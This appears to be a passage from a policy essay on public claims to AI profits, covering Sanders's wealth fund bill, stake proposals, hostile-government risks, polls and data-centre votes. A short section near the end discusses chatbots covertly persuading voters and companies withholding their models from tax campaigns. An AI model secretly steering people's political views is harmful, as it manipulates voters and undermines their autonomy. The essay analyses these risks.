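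Services hold their value against inflation because the state promises an operation or a flat, whatever it costs. Rome fixed its ration in wheat for the same reason. But a government can let waiting lists grow or stop repairing the flats, and people may take years to notice how much they have lost.

Legal status also matters. Alaska's dividend formula was law, but the legislature stopped following it. A constitutional right to a stated share of income would be harder to ignore, because one year's majority could not change it alone. It would also be riskier for the state, which might have to pay the full amount during a war or a slump.

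Even individual ownership does not guarantee that people will keep their assets. In late 2010 Hungary's elected government told about three million people with private pension accounts to return to the state scheme or lose the right to earn further state pension. All but about 100,000 returned, and the state took over assets worth around a tenth of GDP. Everyone affected knew about it, but the government succeeded because it promised people state pensions in exchange for their property and made refusal expensive.

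### If the government turned against its people

| Form | What a hostile government could do | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Ban or seize the gifts | Appeal to donors abroad |
| Basic services | Evict its critics or refuse them treatment | Share what they have |
| Basic income | Stop the payments, for everyone or for its critics | Live on savings, fund an opposition or leave |
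| Wealth fund | Keep the returns and use the shares to command companies | Very little, unless the fund's managers could refuse |
| Basic capital | Freeze accounts or cancel shares | Use assets held abroad, or vote out directors who cooperate |
| Basic capital with switches | Seize the machines or jam the signals | Stop production, if enough owners act together |

Under a hostile government, a wealth fund would be much worse for citizens than its place in Trammell and Ho's ordering implies. The fund's extra control over capital belongs to the state, so citizens benefit from that control only while they control the state. A ruler who took over a fund that owned most of the AI industry would get both the income and the companies. With a UBI, private owners would still hold the capital, and they might resist the ruler for their own reasons or just as easily make a deal.

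The advantage of cash over services is that people can save it or give it to a banned newspaper. But they would have to do so before the payments stopped, and a government that could see every bank transfer might punish them for the donation.

People could protect UBC holdings from their own government by keeping them in another country, but they would then depend on that country's government. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of which were held in the European Union. A small country whose people lived on shares in American AI companies would risk losing that income in a dispute with the US government.

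## Are voters and governments already claiming a share of AI profits?

American politicians argued in 2026 about who should own the AI companies, although few Americans had yet lost a job to AI. President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and the head of OpenAI all suggested giving the public shares in these companies. Their proposals are an early test of whether people can turn political power into income from AI. The test is easier than it would be after advanced AI, because American workers in 2026 could still strike and taxes on their wages still supplied much of the government's revenue.

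### Half of every large AI company

The largest claim is in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robots or large AI models. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the federal government owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so someone who had owned 10% would then own 5%.

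The Treasury would get half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from roughly 60% to 30%. The Treasury could then block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

Seven commissioners would cast the state's votes and choose directors for the companies' boards. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and the fund's solvency, even when doing so cost other shareholders money.

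Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, which would be difficult for Google because its search engine now relies on AI. Reason (2026) compares the bill to seizing property, since companies would have to hand over stock even if their shareholders objected. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would treat a company that left as American if its old shareholders still held most of it, unless the company had substantial business in its new country.

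### Less than a week's pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates the fund's value at current share prices and suggests paying out 5% a year:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 342 million people = about $1,020 each

The arithmetic is right, but the bill does not guarantee anyone this money. Even Alaska's dividend has more legal backing. The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs. Congress would have to pass another law to release the money, and could spend it on health care or housing instead of cheques.

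It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The fund could not be required to sell shares to make payouts, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Since the state would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid about $630 billion in 2024. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not make a profit. If AI companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, each American would get about $200.

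The median full-time worker in America earned about $1,200 a week in 2025, so even the full $1,020 would be less than a week's pay. The fund would have to grow about 60-fold to pay every American a year's median wage. That much growth would be extraordinary today, but it is more plausible if AI makes the economy a hundred times larger. Supporters of public ownership therefore have good reason to want the shares before most of that growth happens.

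Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses instead of the government if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the payout would still halve if the shares lost half their value.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It was still in committee in mid-August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

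### Shares as a gift

Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called the idea a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest more to a desire for profit than to populism. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump would rather give people a stake in the companies ("pre-distribution") than send them cash.

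Trump's government already owned parts of other companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants that the federal government had already awarded without asking for shares. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* counts $10 billion in federal money spent or promised in exchange for stakes, most of it for Intel. Any gains go to the government, and households get no dividend. Trump also ordered officials in 2025 to design a national wealth fund, but the Cato Institute reports that those plans stalled.

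In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay its returns directly to citizens, and in July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its shares (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for such a transfer. Fortune (2026) reports that the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares.

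If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $124 per American. Paying out 5% of the stake's value each year would give each person about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave a 5% stake, the yearly payment would be about $100 per person.

Altman proposed much more in 2021. Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, describes his plan for large companies to contribute shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, so the total would pass 5% in the third year. Like Earl Grey in 1831, he may now hope that a small concession will prevent a large one. But hardly anyone was threatening to take his company's shares when he made the earlier proposal, so fear cannot fully explain his willingness to share.

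Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but in June it was "sitting it out" while OpenAI discussed donating shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for higher taxes on the rich and perhaps on AI companies specifically. He warned other billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, an angry public would impose a bad one. Elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model make concessions for much the same reason. Amodei has also written that taxes on AI companies could fund a universal basic income, according to Quartz (2026), but companies that support such a tax pay nothing until a legislature passes it.

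In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, a former Treasury minister, has argued for a national wealth fund that would help give every citizen some capital. The government already has a National Wealth Fund, but it invests in British industry and pays citizens nothing.

"Trump Accounts", which Congress created in 2025, are the closest thing to universal basic capital that has become law, though they are much smaller. The government invests $1,000 in the stock market for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes similar accounts for adults, with shares in technology companies. Other politicians would start with ordinary taxes. In August Senator Ron Wyden published a draft plan to end federal tax breaks for data centres, including one that lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment in its first year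 (Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*).

| Measure | What the public would get | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company | Not law |
| Altman's suggestion | 5% of each leading AI company | Not law |
| Wyden's draft | More tax from data centres | Not law |
| Byrne's fund | Capital for British citizens | Not law |
| Stakes in Intel and others | Gains for the government, no cheques | In force |
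| Trump Accounts | $1,000 for each child born 2025–28 | In force, paid for by the government |

### Regulating a company you own

A government that owned shares in AI companies would have a reason to protect them. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

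Voters would also have a reason to protect the companies. If a new safety rule reduced the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100. AI companies could campaign against such a rule by telling people how much it would cut their payments. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing AI companies, but Congress could rescue them with other money.

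Norway owns most of its main oil company and also taxes it heavily. But Norway controlled the industry from the start, while the US government in 2026 was still asking AI companies for voluntary promises.

Other critics fear too much interference. The American Action Forum argues that government directors would give companies bad incentives and slow innovation, and the Cato Institute cites a survey in which most finance economists thought government stakes were harmful. Supporters such as the LPE Project value the board seats because they would give the public a say in company decisions as well as a share of the returns. A 5% stake would avoid most of the interference, but it would still give the government a financial interest in the companies' success and hardly any power over what they did.

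### A wealth fund for a country in debt

Schena (2026) defines a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests surplus government revenue. The United States has no surplus, and it borrowed about $1.8 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. If it bought AI shares, it would in effect be borrowing to invest. Suppose it borrowed $100 at 4% interest to buy shares. If the shares returned 7% in a year, it would gain $3 after interest. If they fell by 20%, it would have $80 in shares and owe $104.

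Sanders and Altman would avoid this because the government would not pay for its shares. But sending people cheques from the fund would still mean borrowing more than necessary, because the government could use that $350 billion a year to cut its borrowing by about a fifth. The same is true of any other tax-funded payment, and a government may reasonably think jobless households need the money more. In an economy without wages, the shares might also be one of the few reliable sources of revenue left.

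### What Americans tell pollsters

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". The firm surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. It told half of them that "a Senator" had proposed the idea and the other half that Sanders had, and 64% of the second group supported it. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48% when the question named him, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

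These figures probably overstate how firmly people hold the view. Most supporters chose "somewhat support", and the published results show no "not sure" option for this question. When other questions in the survey offered that option, between 33% and 56% of people chose it. The question also did not mention the cost to shareholders, who include many people saving for retirement.

Support seems lower when a question mentions the government. In an August survey of 1,000 registered voters by the Napolitan News Service (2025), only 23% thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, while 56% disapproved. Yet 43% of the same voters favoured the Intel deal and 38% opposed it. Opinion Today (2026) lists a CNBC poll from July 2026 that also found voters wary of government ownership.

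Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes another poll, of 1,000 adults from 3 to 8 June, in which people could tick any of seven policies. The most popular was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, but only 39.9% ticked it. Free retraining got 37.3%, and 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. In a 2026 survey by JUST Capital, 65% said everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies create. Many Americans therefore like the idea of a share, but fewer choose it from a list of policies, so a politician who promised one could not count on support from all of the 69%.

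### Votes against data centres

Voters had more direct power over data centres. On 3 November 2026, they sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents complained mostly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

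These votes are better evidence of political power than any poll because they decided the law. They also did not depend on anyone's threat to stop working, so this kind of leverage could outlast wages. But a company that loses a vote in one town can build in the next, and a town that blocks a data centre earns nothing from it. A town could instead sell its consent for a share of the profits, although it would get little if its neighbours would accept less.

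### Whose wishes become law

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls on 1,779 proposed policies between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. Once they accounted for the wishes of richer people and organised interest groups, the average citizen's wishes had almost no separate effect. Even when four-fifths of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time.

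J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien challenged this in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. But that count weights narrow and wide disagreements equally. Gilens had earlier found that policy followed the rich when the two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points.

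The "rich" in this dispute are people at about the 90th percentile of household income, roughly $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Most of them are professionals, who would lose their salaries to advanced AI like everyone else. Verasight found that support for the stock transfer was already similar across income levels. If well-paid lawyers and engineers came to need transfers, politicians who listen mainly to them might end up doing what the majority wanted.

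The owners of AI companies would remain on the other side, and Gilens and Page found that business groups had influence of their own. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. The industry is divided, since Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that wants stronger rules. But both sums are tiny next to what the owners could lose. If they spent a thousand times what Leading the Future raised, that would be almost eight times the cost of all the 2024 federal campaigns, but less than 2% of the $7 trillion that Sanders wants to take.

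The data-centre votes suggest that political spending can fail when people care about an issue and can see its effects. It may work better on a tax bill that few voters follow. Neither the ballot measures nor the older studies show what owners would do if most of their wealth were at stake.

### Chatbots as campaigners

AI companies could also use their products to change voters' minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

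Secretly changing people's political views with AI seems much harder than doing it openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

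A one-point shift in the vote could decide a close election, and a company with hundreds of millions of users might secretly try to cause one, but it would risk a scandal for a small gain. Open persuasion is the greater danger to supporters of redistribution if they cannot use it too. In 2026 anyone could rent a capable model and argue back. If a few companies controlled the best AI and refused to work for campaigns that wanted to tax them, those campaigns would lack a tool that beats debate champions.

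### Asking before the wages are gone

By December 2026, Americans had not secured a regular payment from AI profits, even though they had votes and jobs and many of them supported the idea. Pessimists could reasonably take this as a bad sign, because people who cannot get a share while employers still need them may find it harder later.

But unemployment was low, so most people did not yet need the money, and legislators rarely create large programmes for a disaster that has not happened. Congress, for example, passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, after years of mass unemployment. Voters without wages would have far more reason to demand transfers and to punish politicians who refused. Polls of people with jobs cannot measure how strong that demand would be.

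People would need transfers more as their work gave them less leverage, so their best chance to secure them may come after many have lost their jobs but while employers still need the remaining workers. That period could be short. Congress passed the Social Security Act almost six years after the 1929 stock market crash, while in the fastest of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse after about three years.
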